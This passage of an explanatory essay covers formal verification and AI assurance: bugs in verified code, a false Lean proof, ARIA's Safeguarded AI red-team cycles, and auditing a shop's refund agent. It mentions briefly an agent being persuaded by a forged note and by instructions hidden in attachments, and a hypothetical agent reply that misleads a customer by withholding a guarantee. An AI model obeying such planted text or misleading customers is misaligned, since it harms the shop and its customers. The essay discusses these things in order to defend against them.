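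*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an April 2026 test of a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression program. The test used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. According to the passage that jmason.ie quotes, 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the verified application code. The article does report two bugs. One let an attacker make the program unavailable, and it existed because nobody had written a specification that ruled this out. The other was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. It was in the unverified support software that every compiled Lean program relies on.

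In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built verified programs to check the output of other reasoning tools. Reviewers found defects in the specifications, in the published standards that the specifications followed, and in the trusted code that reads the input files, which no human had read. Two components could interpret the same text differently, and one false proof got through this way. The agents built two checkers for each file format, which exposed many silent errors as disagreements between the checkers. But if both checkers contained the same misreading of the format, they could give the same wrong answer.

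A faulty proof tool is rarer but potentially worse, because it can affect everything people have proved with it. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a few lines that Lean marked as a correct proof of the theorem, whose real formal proof takes 13 million lines. The bug affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that fuzzing has revealed many errors in other tools, including 50 in the program analyser Frama-C. Fuzzing also found wrong verdicts from commercial tools that chip designers use for final approval.

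According to the newsletter Computer Things, errors in the prover are much rarer than any other cause of failure in verified code. One such cause is a wrong specification. For example, a function called "inc", for "increment", might subtract one, yet it is provably correct if the specification requires only that it turn one whole number into another.

*Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) describes a large project to verify the code shared by almost all programs in the language Rust. It reports no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities and attributes this to good earlier testing. The project did find wrong results from one group of processor operations, missing safety warnings and inaccurate documentation. Writing a specification forces people to be exact, so some of the benefit comes before anyone has proved anything.

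These reports cover only bugs that somebody found and chose to publish, so they do not give the true share of each type. They are still consistent with the theory. A checked proof rules out errors inside its boundary, so any that remain are in the specification, the surroundings or, occasionally, the checker.

An organisation under pressure may also weaken a correct specification. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) describes one that adopts a specification and finds that its code fails the proof. It can repair the code or weaken the specification until the proof passes, and the second choice looks like ordinary engineering judgement. The shop, for example, might respond to the voucher problem by redefining "refund" as "bank transfer". A Common Criteria applicant can similarly change its security target to exclude a vulnerability. *After Cheap Discovery* therefore recommends reviewing changes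 to a specification as strictly as changes to code. It also warns that if designers trust the wrong component and write that trust into the specification, the proof will show only that the system meets a mistaken specification.

### The change of course at Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the largest test of these ideas described here, a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that powerful AI could do valuable work behind a "gatekeeper" that checks each output mathematically. ARIA hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only this way.

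In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million part of the plan that would have developed specialised AI for the purpose. David Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* gives as a second reason that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now builds open-source tools that AI agents can use to model and verify systems, and applies them first to cybersecurity. Dalrymple's favourite early candidate was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

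The new direction is a partial concession to the critics, since software has much clearer boundaries than human bodies or conversations. The programme still addresses the original problem, though. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must still examine. Part of the programme is about how they can do this, for example with software that looks for surprising consequences of a draft specification. Another part is about how the people affected could help decide which risks are acceptable.

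ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals, treats the specification as a likely point of failure. Teams work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building and verifying a component against a stated threat model, an independent team attacks it for one week, and they spend the last week studying the results and choosing the next target. The attackers can watch the whole development process. ARIA tests components this way because the specification may be incomplete, the threat model may omit real attacks, and assumptions may fail in use.

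The call excludes social engineering (deceiving people into helping an attacker), wrongly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels such as timing or power use. ARIA estimates that the remaining attacks account for 30 to 40 per cent of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. A forged note that persuades the refund agent has more in common with social engineering than with a software bug, so success in this programme would provide little evidence about the shop's second requirement. In early December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page still invited applications and did not name the teams funded in the first round, so there are no results to judge yet.

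### Specifying the conditions instead

Aviation regulators also have to deal with tasks that nobody can define exactly, such as recognising a runway from the pixels in an image. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning therefore relies heavily on the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. For a camera that finds runways, these might include altitude, visibility, the angle of the sun and the type of runway. The applicant describes the conditions, shows that the training and test data cover them properly, measures performance within them, and arranges for the system to detect when it has left them.

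This replaces one impossible specification with a list of ranges that an auditor can check. It works because testers can measure every answer against the runway's true position, and because nobody controls the weather to make it resemble the test data.

The shop could write similar conditions for its agent: emails in German or English, at most 2,000 characters, no attachments, about a single order. A simple program could send everything else to staff. This would remove some attacks, such as instructions hidden in an attached document, but a forged note from the accounts department can still satisfy every condition.

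Conditions also leave the original question open. Within the permitted range, somebody still has to decide which replies are misleading.

### Does an audit avoid the problem?

An auditor can start work without a formal definition, so audits can cover requirements that proofs cannot. An experienced consumer lawyer would object to the kettle reply at once, even if she could not write a rule that covers every such case. Courts have long decided what counts as misleading without a mathematical definition.

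However, the result still depends on how the lawyer defines "misleading", and another lawyer may define it slightly differently. Suppose the laboratory finds nothing misleading in 6,000 replies and reports the bound of 1 in 2,000. A second reader who objected to 1 per cent of the same replies would count 60 instead of zero. The uncertainty about the word "misleading" would then be far larger than the uncertainty from sampling, but the report would include only the uncertainty from sampling.

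Written behaviour policies can make some of this judgement public. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic a constitution for Claude, which describe how the companies want their models to behave. Auditors can use these documents as criteria, much as they use a security target. Outsiders can see in advance what the developer has promised, and testers can derive test cases from the text.

A policy is written in prose, so its important words need interpretation. The Model Spec has treated deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as a kind of lying. Whether the kettle reply breaks this rule depends on whether the model withheld the guarantee "deliberately" or simply did not produce the sentence, and two competent auditors could disagree about that. Ammann notes that it is also unclear how a constitution translates into a model's actual behaviour,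 while a formal specification is at least explicit about what it requires.

The shop could make its policy more definite by adding decided cases. One entry might read: "If you refuse a return because the 30 days are over, and the customer mentions a fault, you must mention the two-year guarantee." After a hundred entries, auditors would agree more often, and an ordinary program could check compliance with some of them. New kinds of complaint would still require judgement, and the collection would grow as case law does.

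What the auditors publish therefore determines whether the audit hides the problem. They could have two people independently judge the same sample of replies, report how often the two disagreed, and attach the borderline replies with the reasons for each decision. The shop could then read the kettle reply and decide whether it agrees with the auditors about what counts as misleading a customer. It could not do this if the auditors stated only that the agent "does not mislead customers".
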